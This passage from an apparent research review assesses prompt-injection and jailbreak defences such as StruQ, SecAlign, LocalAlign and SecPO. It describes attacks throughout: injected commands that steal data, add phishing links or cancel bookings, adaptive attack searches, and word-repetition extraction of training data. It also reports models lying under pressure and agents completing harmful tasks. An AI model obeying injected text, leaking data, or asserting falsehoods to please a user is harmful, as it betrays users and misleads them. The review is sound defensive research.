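The published results provide little evidence about new objectives, because the attacker's goal was always data theft. Shi and colleagues also tested goals such as unauthorized financial transactions but left out the results, saying that the trends were similar. The warning they used to produce the correct replies mentioned private information, so the model may partly have learned to protect passport numbers rather than to ignore commands in retrieved text. Adding the same warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt reduced TAP's success on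 the calendar to 6.2%, but a warning about private information would do little to stop the model from obeying a command in the hotel's email to cancel a booking.

### Training on harmless injections

Another group of defences trains on injected commands with no malicious goal. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) put the developer's instruction and the outside data in separate fields. Reserved tokens mark the fields, and a filter deletes these tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. They trained the model to follow only the instruction field. They left half the training examples unchanged. In the other half, wherever a task came with outside data, they inserted a second instruction into that data, chosen at random from the same collection of tasks.

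The StruQ paper tested its trained models by injecting a command to print a particular word, which was not among the injected commands in training. Handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time on two 7-billion-parameter models. Automated searches succeeded more often. On the Llama model, StruQ reduced the success rate of TAP from 97% to 9%, but it reduced that of GCG, a gradient-based search, only from 97% to 58%. On the Mistral model, TAP still succeeded 36% of the time.

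Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to injections adapted to the user's task. In 68% of the TAP attacks on the two StruQ models, the injected text was closely related in meaning to the original instruction, whereas the injections in training were unrelated to it. The attacker's goal was the same in all these tests, so the attacks differed in how well they concealed it.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of replies instead. For an injected input $x$, the good reply $y_w$ answers the user's task and the bad reply $y_l$ answers the injected command. Divide the probability that the model in training gives to $y_w$ by the probability it gives to $y_l$, and let $m$ be the logarithm of the result. Let $m_0$ be the same quantity for the original model. Training minimizes

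$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta(m-m_0)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good reply more strongly than the original did. Its developers say that SecAlign in its current form cannot defend against jailbreaks or data extraction, so they claim protection only against commands hidden in data.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that a model trained with SecAlign could look secure because it no longer worked properly. SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to ignore whatever came last, including the user's own request. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools, no attacks succeeded, but the model completed only 15.5% of its ordinary tasks. When about half the training injections were placed at the beginning instead, the model completed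 84.5%, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time.

The replies used in training also affected how far the protection extended. Meta-SecAlign uses replies that the model itself wrote before the training. When the researchers instead used replies written by GPT-5, attack success on InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, was 28.5% rather than 0.5%. Both versions were trained on the same kinds of injection, so a defence can generalize poorly even if its training covers the right attacks.

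When trained on its own replies, Meta-SecAlign seemed to generalize very well, although the attacks tested here were static. Its training data contained only general text tasks without tools, yet it reduced attack success from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. In both benchmarks, the attacker wants the agent to misuse its tools, a different objective from getting an unrelated question answered.

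### How much protection remains against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested several defences on AgentDojo with both its static attack and an adaptive search. In the adaptive search, a language model kept revising the injected text after seeing how the defended system responded. The adaptive rates below are the share of 80 scenarios in which the search found at least one working attack within 800 queries.

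| Defence | Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign training | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 |
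| PromptGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Meta-SecAlign reduced attack success by 86% in relative terms against the static attack, but by only 4% against the adaptive search. Attacks did take more queries after the training, with the median rising from 14 to 37, but that would hardly hinder a patient attacker. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

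Nasr and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack StruQ. This approach succeeded in every case they tried, both against StruQ and against circuit breakers, a defence against harmful requests. Most of the attacks on the defences trained on known attacks worked by imitating system-level instructions, which fits the earlier evidence that models confuse the sources of text.

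These failures came from a stronger attack method. The attacker against StruQ wanted the model to print a fixed word, as in the original evaluation, and the AgentDojo attacks used goals from the same benchmark as the static test. However, Meta-SecAlign's training did not include agent tasks, so unfamiliar goals could also have contributed to its 96%.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) help to separate these explanations in *SecPO*. They applied the Meta-SecAlign training to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and attacked it with the same kind of adaptive search. The search succeeded on 93.7% of plain text tasks, which resemble the training tasks, and on 78.8% of agent tasks, compared with 100% and 81.3% without the training. Since the training helped very little even on familiar tasks, the strength of the attack explains most of the failure.

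Nasr and colleagues note that training image classifiers on weak attacks, or on attacks prepared in advance, did not generalize. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only to the kinds of attack the search covered. This suggests training on harder prompt injections, and researchers have tried to make both the attacker's goal and the injection's wording harder to resist.

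### Goals close to the user's task

Suppose a traveller asks a model whether they need a visa, and a web page the model reads contains a command to name the capital of France. The model can easily learn to answer "yes" rather than "Paris". A command to say whether travellers of another nationality need a visa is harder to resist, because "no" is also a plausible answer to the original question.

Gong, Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *LocalAlign* that earlier defences mostly trained on easy contrasts of the first kind. They say the model therefore learns only a loose boundary around the correct reply, rejecting distant answers but not wrong answers close to it. They attribute this to a fixed set of handwritten targets. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign don't quite fit that description, because their targets are answers to many randomly chosen instructions. But answers to random instructions are usually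 far from the correct reply, so the objection still applies.

As evidence, Gong and colleagues measured how similar the attacker's desired answer was to the correct one, and how likely a model trained with SecAlign was to give the attacker's answer. The model tended to be more likely to give answers closer to the correct one, but the correlation between distance and likelihood was only −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The experiments with their own defence support the idea more strongly.

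LocalAlign starts from a model that already has Meta-SecAlign training. For each example, a language model writes an injected command. The command must involve a similar task, use the same data and have a different answer. Training gives more weight to examples where the model prefers the correct reply less strongly. To measure how much the close answers help, Gong and colleagues also trained a version with ordinary SecAlign examples and kept the rest of the method the same. The table shows the highest success rate among several handwritten attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, using datasets not used in training.

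| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign with ordinary examples | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several documents (HotpotQA) | 74.0% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Questions about scientific papers (Qasper) | 83.0% | 45.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% |
| Agents with tools (InjecAgent) | 81.1% | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0% |
| General knowledge questions (MMLU) | 90.4% | 8.2% | 14.1% | 0% |

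The last two columns are nearly a matched control, and close answers improved robustness in all four settings. Robustness improved even on InjecAgent, which tests for misuse of tools, although the examples written for LocalAlign were text tasks. Learning to reject subtle wrong answers apparently also helped the model reject unauthorized actions. On two other datasets, almost no attacks succeeded against any of the trained versions.

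The gain was smaller but still large against adaptive attacks. Gong and colleagues tested this with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defence. Its attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time without a defence, 65.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% with LocalAlign, averaged over HotpotQA and Qasper.

This test probably varied the attacker's goal as well. *PISmith* (2026) uses four kinds of injected task, which try to make the model include a phishing link, advertise a product, refuse the user's request with a made-up excuse, or pretend that the system has broken down. Gong and colleagues say they followed the original data sources, but they report only averages, so it is unclear whether LocalAlign stopped phishing as well as it stopped false excuses.

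### Adversarial training during the search

LocalAlign avoids a compute-intensive search for better injection wording. Gong and colleagues estimated that adding a GCG search to their training would take about 31,900 GPU-hours, whereas ordinary fine-tuning took 2.5 hours on two GPUs. Chen and colleagues made such a search practical for SecPO by having language models write the attacks and running many requests in parallel. For each training example, an attacking model proposed eight injections per round for 30 rounds. Another model scored the replies of the current version of the defended model, and training used the best of the 240 injections. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

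SecPO also changes the SecAlign loss. The original loss measures progress against the untrained model's behaviour on the injected input, where that model tends to obey the attacker. SecPO instead uses its behaviour on the same input without the injection as the baseline.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the untrained model gives the correct reply a probability of 0.1 and the attacker's reply 0.9 when the injection is present, and the reverse when it is absent. Partway through training, both replies have a probability of 0.5 on the injected input. Then $m=0$, because the two replies are equally likely. With $\beta=1$, the two losses are

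$$\text{SecAlign: } \log\left(1+\tfrac{0.1}{0.9}\right)\approx 0.11,\qquad \text{SecPO: } \log\left(1+\tfrac{0.9}{0.1}\right)\approx 2.30.$$

The SecAlign loss is already small, so further training changes the model little, even though the model would still obey the attacker half the time. The SecPO loss is large, so training keeps moving the model towards the correct reply.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on the injections found during the Llama run, without searching for new ones. They then tested it with attack methods not used to create the training data.

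| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text tasks, adaptive search | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Agent tasks (AgentDojo), adaptive search | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Agent tasks in 12 domains (DTaP), fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP cases with a goal close to the user's task | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |
| DTaP cases with several injections | 51.2% | 33.3% | 3.3% |

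The AgentDojo result is the best evidence so far that training on harmless injections can protect against a different objective. The training examples were general text tasks, including one where the injected command asked for an anagram of "fire". Yet the model became much better at resisting attempts to make an agent misuse its tools, with a relative fall of 0.89 in attack success even when the attacker had 800 tries. This was not because it refused more tasks in general, since it completed ordinary AgentDojo tasks slightly more often than the original model (90.7% against 89.7%).

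DTaP includes a wider range of attacker goals. In one case, the attacker injects text to make a medical assistant give a wrong but plausible diagnosis. In another, the goal is to make a shopping assistant send the user's email and shipping address to an outsider. The model trained with SecPO gave the correct diagnosis and kept the address private, whereas the one trained with Meta-SecAlign obeyed the attacker both times.

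The protection was weaker when the attacker's goal was close to the user's task. Attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time in these cases, and the figures imply about 6% for the rest of DTaP. Without the defense, the rates were 58.8% and about 48%, so the defense cut them by 79% and 88%. This supports Gong and colleagues' argument that close goals are harder to resist, but the difference is modest. However, DTaP's attacks were fixed in advance, and its overall rate averages many goals, so that rate could hide a serious weakness to one of them.

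SecPO also relies on the surrounding software to put all untrusted text in a separate field, and Chen and colleagues assume that the software does this correctly. They exclude jailbreaks because, in a jailbreak, the user is the attacker.

The goals researchers choose may also differ from those of real attackers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 346 injections on public web pages that tried to add links promoting a website, across 184 hosts, but only 13 that attempted data theft, across 10 hosts. Theft may be more common in private email, and a single theft can do more damage than many unwanted links. Even so, testing a defence only against data theft, as in the published Gemini results, leaves out much of what an agent would encounter on the web.

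### False evidence without a command

Like an instruction hierarchy, these defences are not designed to stop false claims that contain no command. Gong and colleagues tested their models on three question-answering datasets with false information planted in the documents. The attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time without a defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign, so even LocalAlign reduced the success rate by only 12% in relative terms.

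LocalAlign was much more effective against injected commands, including those designed to produce answers close to the correct one. Its protection therefore depends more on the presence of a command than on the attacker's goal.

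## Does training against harmful requests protect against falsehoods, data leaks and harmful actions?

Defences against prompt injection do not cover attacks by the user. Developers counter those attacks by training models to decline harmful requests. No published experiment appears to have tested, with both a matched control and adaptive attacks, whether this training also protects against false answers, leaked data or harmful actions. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary preference training, tests of finished models, and consistency training, a method researchers have used against both jailbreaks and false answers.

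### An early comparison before and after training

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) followed four small models through preference training: Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Preference training teaches a model to favour whichever of two replies people preferred. The data were about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred replies. The researchers then trained one version of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO, two common algorithms.

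| Quality measured | Test | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing wrong actions | 983 short descriptions of immoral acts | 31% fewer missed |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% lower accuracy |
| Privacy | 1,800 requests for information the user had asked the model to protect | 12% more leakage |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 biased statements | 150% more agreement |
| Toxic language | Unfinished sentences that invite abuse | Little change |

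The models clearly improved only at recognizing wrong actions, which is the quality closest to what the training data rewarded. They failed to recognize 56.8% of the immoral acts before training, and 38.3% or 40.3% afterwards, depending on the algorithm.

Truthfulness fell mostly while the models were imitating preferred replies, whereas privacy leakage rose mostly in the later stage, when they learned from comparisons. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the comparisons made the models more willing to comply with the latest request without teaching them why privacy matters. They attribute the models' agreement with stereotypes to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user appears to believe.

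This was a careful comparison for its time, since it used the same models, data and tests at every stage. But it does not isolate the effect of training against harmful requests. The training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the helpfulness data could account for all of the extra leakage. The tests were mostly ordinary questions rather than attacks, and no control model received the same amount of unrelated training. The models are also small and old. The study does establish that training with "harmless" among its goals can make a model less truthful and more likely to leak data.

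### Talking a model into a falsehood

A user may be able to get a false answer from a model just by insisting on it, and often needs no disguise or special string. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and then argued for a wrong option over three turns. GPT-4o's accuracy on a hard test of professional knowledge fell from 55.9% to 27.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 37.4% to 1.3%.

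They also used safety questions, each with one safe answer. Under the same kind of pressure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the safe answer only 4.2% of the time. Its safety tuning evidently did not make it stick to a safe answer when a user argued against that answer.

Later models are better at keeping a correct answer when a user disputes it. In *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark in which the user asserts a wrong answer, GPT-4 followed the error more than half the time, while GPT-5 stayed correct in 96% of cases. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, challenged correct answers from nine reasoning models with eight follow-up messages in random order. The messages included "Are you sure?", insults, false claims of expertise and the suggestion of a particular wrong answer. Eight of the nine models were significantly more consistent than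 GPT-4o.

The exception was Claude 4.5, which had the highest accuracy before any pressure (94.9%) but averaged 86.3% across the follow-up rounds, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. In the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack. A model family can therefore be very good at ignoring injected commands and still give way to a user who doubts its answers. This contrast is tentative, though, because *PARROT* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that rarely follow an asserted error.

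The most detailed results for 2026 models come from Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. They switched off the reasoning modes of eight models and asked them 200 questions. After the first answer to each question, they pushed a fixed claim for three turns. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model endorsed the claim at the end, excluding those in which it already endorsed it at the start.

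| What the user pushed | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted only by combining 4 to 16 clues | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Only the first four rows concern falsehoods or invented facts, since the last two are about opinions. In the puzzles, each shallow question was paired with a deep one that had the same clues and differed only in what the user asked. The deep questions produced more concessions in every model, probably because the claim was harder to check.

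Most of these concessions came from models that could not solve the puzzle. Models conceded 3.5% of the time on deep puzzles they could solve reliably, compared with 35.5% on those they could not solve. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna the maximum amount of reasoning, the two models solved nearly all the deep puzzles, and their rates of adopting a wrong answer fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. Their safety tuning was the same in both runs, so this protection came from being able to work out the answer.

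When nobody can work out the answer, training seems to matter more, and models differ. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never asserted an invented figure, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 35.6% of conversations. Visible safety behaviour also didn't guarantee that a model would resist pressure. In 53 of the 303 conversations where a model offered the user crisis resources, it also endorsed the choice the user was pressing for.

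The wording of the pressure hardly mattered. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, slightly more than fallacious arguments or emotional appeals. Li, Krishnan and Padman found large differences between messages, but only some of their messages named a wrong answer. Those that simply proposed one were among the most effective against every model. Giving the model a specific falsehood apparently matters more than the rhetoric around it.

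The messages were written in advance and did not adapt to the model, so an attacker who tailored them might exceed the 1.3%. Geiping and colleagues had needed an optimized string to make a model misname the president. Nobody has reported a comparable search for strings that work against these eight models.

Models that hold firm on easy facts in text may still give way on easy facts in a picture. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models' answers to chains of visual questions, starting with questions they could answer directly from the image. On those, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way 71% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 57%, although both almost never conceded an easily checked fact in text. Grok 4.6 gave way only 2.3% of the time on the first question, but 26.4% on the fifth. The attacker wants a false answer in both studies, so this is a failure to generalize within one objective.

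A model can also state something that its other answers show it believes is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for this by asking for a model's belief neutrally and then pressuring it to say something else. Most models lied when pressured. Across 27 models, accuracy rose closely with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), but honesty did not improve with scale. The models date from early 2025 or before, but the result is still a useful warning about the puzzles. More reasoning helped there because nothing pushed the model to mislead, as a company's instruction to hide a product fault would.

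### What training does to truthfulness

All these tests use finished models, so they cannot show whether training against harmful requests helped or hurt. GPT-5, for example, may resist false claims better than GPT-4 because it knows more, because OpenAI trained it against sycophancy, or because refusal training made it less compliant in general.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did compare successive stages of training, although without an attacker. They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would agree with and the other made the opposite claim. The model had to summarize each document. A faithful summary reports what the document claims, whether or not the claim is true.

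Preference training made summaries much less faithful. On safety and social topics, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, summarized 90.9% of the opposing documents faithfully after training on example replies, but only 36.3% after preference training. The share of cases in which it reversed the document's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Safety data is not the only cause, because the gap between agreeable and opposing documents also grew in a separate run without any, by 8.7 percentage points in the first stage and another 11.5 in preference training. The finding also shows that "truthful" can mean factually correct or faithful to a source, and that training can bring the two into conflict. A model that silently corrects its sources might resist a planted page with a false visa rule if it already knows the real one, but it would be a poor choice for summarizing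 a customer's complaint.

Training directly against persuasion can work well, but not for every model. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, fine-tuned models on conversations in which persuasion had succeeded. Mistral 7B then kept its correct answers 79.3% of the time, up from 35.7%, and GPT-4o-mini kept them 98.6% of the time. Llama models stayed below 14% even when trained on their own failures.

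Tan and colleagues added a check similar to the one for over-refusal, because a model that resists every argument also rejects valid corrections. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reject misleading arguments and accept valid corrections. Its accuracy on the safety questions under misleading pressure rose from 4.2% to 76.5%. The training data covered both knowledge and safety questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on only one kind would have protected the model on the other.

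### Consistency training against jailbreaks and sycophancy

Consistency training gives a better reason to expect transfer than most defences do. It is based on the observation that a model often behaves well when asked a question plainly but badly when the same question comes with an irrelevant addition, such as a story or role in a jailbreak, or the user's opinion in a sycophancy test.

The simplest version takes a plain prompt $x_{\text{clean}}$, records the original model's reply $y$, and trains the model to give that reply to the altered prompt $x_{\text{wrapped}}$ by minimizing

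$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta$ is the model being trained. If the travel assistant declines a plain request for a poison recipe, it learns to decline the same request set in a novel. If it gives the right visa rule when asked neutrally, it learns to give the same rule to a customer who is sure that no visa is needed. The right reply is a refusal in the first case and an ordinary answer in the second, so the method does not simply reward refusing. In both cases the model learns to ignore what was added to the plain request, whether a fictional setting or a customer's mistaken belief. A model that learned to do this in general should resist both attacks.

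*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemma and Gemini models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.1% to 73.1%. In the sycophancy experiment, it avoided the user's wrong answer on 89.2% of questions, up from 86.0%.

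Despite the paper's title, the researchers trained one set of models against jailbreaks and a separate set against sycophancy. They report no sycophancy score for the first set or jailbreak score for the second. The paper therefore shows that one technique can address both problems, but it does not show whether solving one helps with the other.

A second version of the method makes the model's internal activations match instead of its words. It did about as well as the first version on sycophancy but much worse on jailbreaks, where attacks on Gemini still succeeded 52.2% of the time. This suggests that sycophancy and jailbreaks may be different failures, since one would otherwise expect the two versions to compare similarly on both.

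*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training against harmful requests protects against false answers, or the reverse. The researchers trained separate copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, against sycophancy, against jailbreaks, and against "frustration", in which a model's replies come to resemble distress after a user repeatedly rejects its work. They then tested every copy on all three problems.

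| Trained against | Sycophancy (original = 1) | Harmful requests answered | Extra compliance when the attacker writes the reply's opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

At face value, training against jailbreaks removed 58% of the sycophancy, while training against sycophancy led the model to comply with only 4% fewer harmful requests, a difference of two requests in a test of 100 prompts. Sycophancy training also reduced the attacker's gain from writing the reply's opening words by about a third, so its effect on harmful requests depended on the attack method.

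The 58% is hard to interpret because the jailbreak training did not work against the harmful requests it targeted, where compliance went from 0.49 to 0.51. Newly acquired resistance to those requests therefore cannot explain why the model became less sycophantic. The change could be a side effect of training the model on its own replies, but the cross-test has no control that would reveal this.

The main table may also mix rates with ratios. For the copy trained against sycophancy, an appendix puts the rate of biased answers at 0.267 before training and 0.039 afterwards, a ratio of 0.15, but the main table gives 0.04, which looks like the rate after training. If the 0.42 for jailbreak training is also a rate, that training made sycophancy worse, because 0.42 is higher than 0.267. The paper's text describes a fall from 1.00 to 0.42, so the error may affect only the 0.04. Even so, the best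 evidence for transfer from harmful requests to falsehoods should not rest on such an uncertain number.

A more informative experiment would start with a model whose jailbreak training succeeded. Irpan and colleagues trained one using different data, which cut jailbreaks on the same Gemma 3 27B from 76.4% to 11.0%. Running their sycophancy test on that model and a matched control would answer the question much more directly.

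The clearest harm is in the frustration row, where compliance with harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, a transfer value of −0.78. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is appropriate when a user keeps rejecting a draft but not when a user keeps asking for a poison. They conclude that consistency training carries over when two problems call for the same correction and can backfire when they call for opposite ones. This explanation fits the frustration result well but the sycophancy result less well, since a model should refuse a harmful request but still answer a mistaken customer.

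If the model's reply to the plain prompt is false or harmful, the method also trains it to reply that way to the altered prompts. Irpan and colleagues filtered their jailbreak data for this reason, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later work in which consistency training made existing misbehaviour worse.

### Secrets in the context

Secrets in a model's context and data memorized in training need different defences. A model can in principle recognize a secret in its context, such as the travel company's password, from an instruction to protect it, but memorized text comes with no such instruction.

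Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju measured a 12% rise in leakage of secrets from the context. This is the main before-and-after result for such secrets, but the test's design limits what it can show. The user gave the model a piece of personal information, asked it to keep the information private, and then asked for it. The test covered 18 types of information, with 100 examples of each. Since the user had supplied the secret, it is debatable whether a reply containing it was a leak. The test measures whether an earlier instruction outweighs a later one, which is closer to an instruction conflict than to theft.

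Refusal training could plausibly help against data leaks, because the right reply to a stranger who asks for a password is a refusal. Wei and colleagues' small experiment offers some support, because the jailbreaks that made Claude v1.3 reveal personal information were largely the ones that also worked on harmful requests. But one of Meng and colleagues' matched comparisons found interference in the reverse direction, where a privacy defence made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

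Stronger results on protecting secrets come from models trained to do so. Wallace and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both trained their instruction-hierarchy models to protect hidden text, so the gains show that direct training works. Neither study included a model trained only to refuse harmful requests, and there seems to be no clean held-out test of whether such training also protects secrets.

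### Memorized training data

The best-known attack on memorized data comes from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Nasr, Carlini and other researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions, the model sometimes dropped its conversational style and output passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details. It output training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. The researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages for roughly $200.

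ChatGPT's extensive safety tuning gave little protection against this attack because a request to repeat a word is harmless, and training a model to recognize harmful requests does not teach it to refuse harmless ones. The tuning had changed how the model normally replied without deleting the text it had memorized, so the model could still output that text once the repetition pushed it out of its normal behaviour. The model that Geiping and colleagues drove into endless output also left the chat format first, which suggests that a defence keeping models in that format could help against both attacks. Training on refusals alone does not obviously do so.

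That model is long out of use, and its failure is weak evidence of how often a current model would leak. A developer can block requests for endless repetition, but the model still contains the memorized text, which another attack could extract. There appears to be no public comparison of how much memorized data can be extracted from 2025 and 2026 models before and after training against harmful requests. Outsiders would struggle to make one for a commercial model because they lack both the earlier checkpoint and the training data needed to check the output.

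Open models remove both obstacles. The training data for the Pythia models is public, so the checkpoints that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju produced would have suited such a test. Testers would need to search for new extraction attacks on each version, since a refusal-trained model might decline a known prompt but still retain the memorized data. They would also need to check whether the model still quotes public documents when a user has a good reason to ask.

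### The same request, given to an agent

For harmful actions, it matters who makes the request. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a message that tricks hotel guests into revealing their card numbers, or asks an agent with an email account to write the message and send it to 200 guests. The attacker wants much the same thing in both cases, so the setting changes more than the objective. If refusals learned in chat don't carry over to the agent, they have failed to generalize across a fairly small change.

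In 2024, Kumar, Lau and colleagues reported in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* that models that refused harmful instructions as chatbots often did not refuse them when operating a web browser. They tested the browser agents on 100 harmful tasks. When people rewrote the requests to get past refusals, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the tasks and one based on o1-preview attempted 63. These figures combine the effects of the browser and the rewriting, so they overstate the effect of the browser alone.

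*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 110 malicious tasks that required several tool calls, in areas such as fraud and harassment. Leading models complied surprisingly often even without a jailbreak. Simple jailbreak templates designed for chatbots also worked on agents after small changes, and the jailbroken agents remained capable enough to complete the tasks.

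Mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues' second explanation for jailbreaks, fits these failures. The models had learned to use tools, but their examples of refusal came mostly from conversations. An agent also receives its task among web pages and tool descriptions that look nothing like a chat, and each step of the task may be harmless on its own. For example, a hotel's assistant normally looks up guests' addresses and sends them email.

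More recent agents seem to do better when the user is the attacker. In the 2025 agent competition, direct attacks led agents to take prohibited actions about as rarely as they led them to produce prohibited content. But the contest tested only agents, so it did not compare an agent with the same model in a chat window. Developers may also have trained the models on harmful agent tasks by then, in which case the result would show that direct training works.

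A clean test would start with a model that has had no safety training on agent tasks, train one of two copies to refuse harmful requests in chat, and give both copies the same requests with and without tools. No such comparison appears to be public for a current model.

Getting a model to take an action planted by a third party is an objective further from the harmful requests used in training. In the competition, indirect attacks caused prohibited actions far more often than direct ones, though an unknown part of that difference is due to the change of channel. Even a perfect detector of harmful requests would let the hotel's cancellation through, because cancelling a booking is an ordinary request.

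## Can a defence against one attack make another attack easier?

Training against harmful requests can do worse than leave other objectives unprotected. The small models that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju put through preference training became less truthful and leaked more private information. Meng and colleagues looked for such side effects across many more defences. Their evaluation method, CrossRiskEval, gives a model $M$ nine scores, which form its risk vector:

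$$\mathbf{R}(M)=(r_1,r_2,\dots,r_9).$$

A higher score always means a worse result. CrossRiskEval compares the scores outside a defence's target area before and after the defence.

| Area | Measure | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | Abusive language in replies |
| Safety | Misuse | Not refusing harmful requests |
| Safety | Exaggerated safety | Refusing harmless requests |
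| Fairness | Bias recognition | Failing to recognize stereotypes |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | Agreeing with stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias query | Not refusing questions that contain stereotypes |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judging privacy violations differently from people |
| Privacy | Privacy query | Not refusing direct requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | Completing real people's email addresses from memory |

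A model's replies vary from run to run, so Meng and colleagues ran the original and defended models in five pairs, with the same prompts and random seed within each pair. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference between the two scores and $s$ the standard deviation of the five differences. The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{5}},$$

and with five pairs, a value above 2.78 or below −2.78 is significant at the 5% level. Invented differences of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 percentage points give $t\approx 9.8$, so even a small change is significant if it is consistent.

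The researchers tested 32 defended models. They trained 18 by applying six defences to three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and took the other 14 from releases by other researchers. They excluded comparisons with very low starting values and small changes, which left 166. Of these, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant side effect. Risk increased in 83 and decreased in 45. General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation, since none of the 18 models they trained lost more than 2.4 points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

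Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 166 comparisons. But the test accounts only for randomness in generating replies. A significant result shows that the defended model behaves differently from the original. Almost any further training could cause that, so the 77.1% is not the share of cases in which the defence itself was responsible. Most of these defences train on fixed examples of preferred replies, erase selected knowledge, edit parts of the network or add noise during training, so they are not adversarial training.

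### Safety defences and private data

Most of the harmful side effects came from defences with other targets. Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained, fairness defences produced 22 increases in other risks and 8 decreases, while safety defences produced 9 increases and 17 decreases. The safety defences' effect on privacy depended heavily on whether the method was DPO, a form of preference training, or Safe Unlearning, which tries to erase a model's harmful knowledge.

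| Model | Privacy measure | Original | DPO | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Direct requests not refused | 5.0% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Email addresses extracted | 20.0% | 15.7% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct requests not refused | 46.2% | 23.2% | 39.3% |
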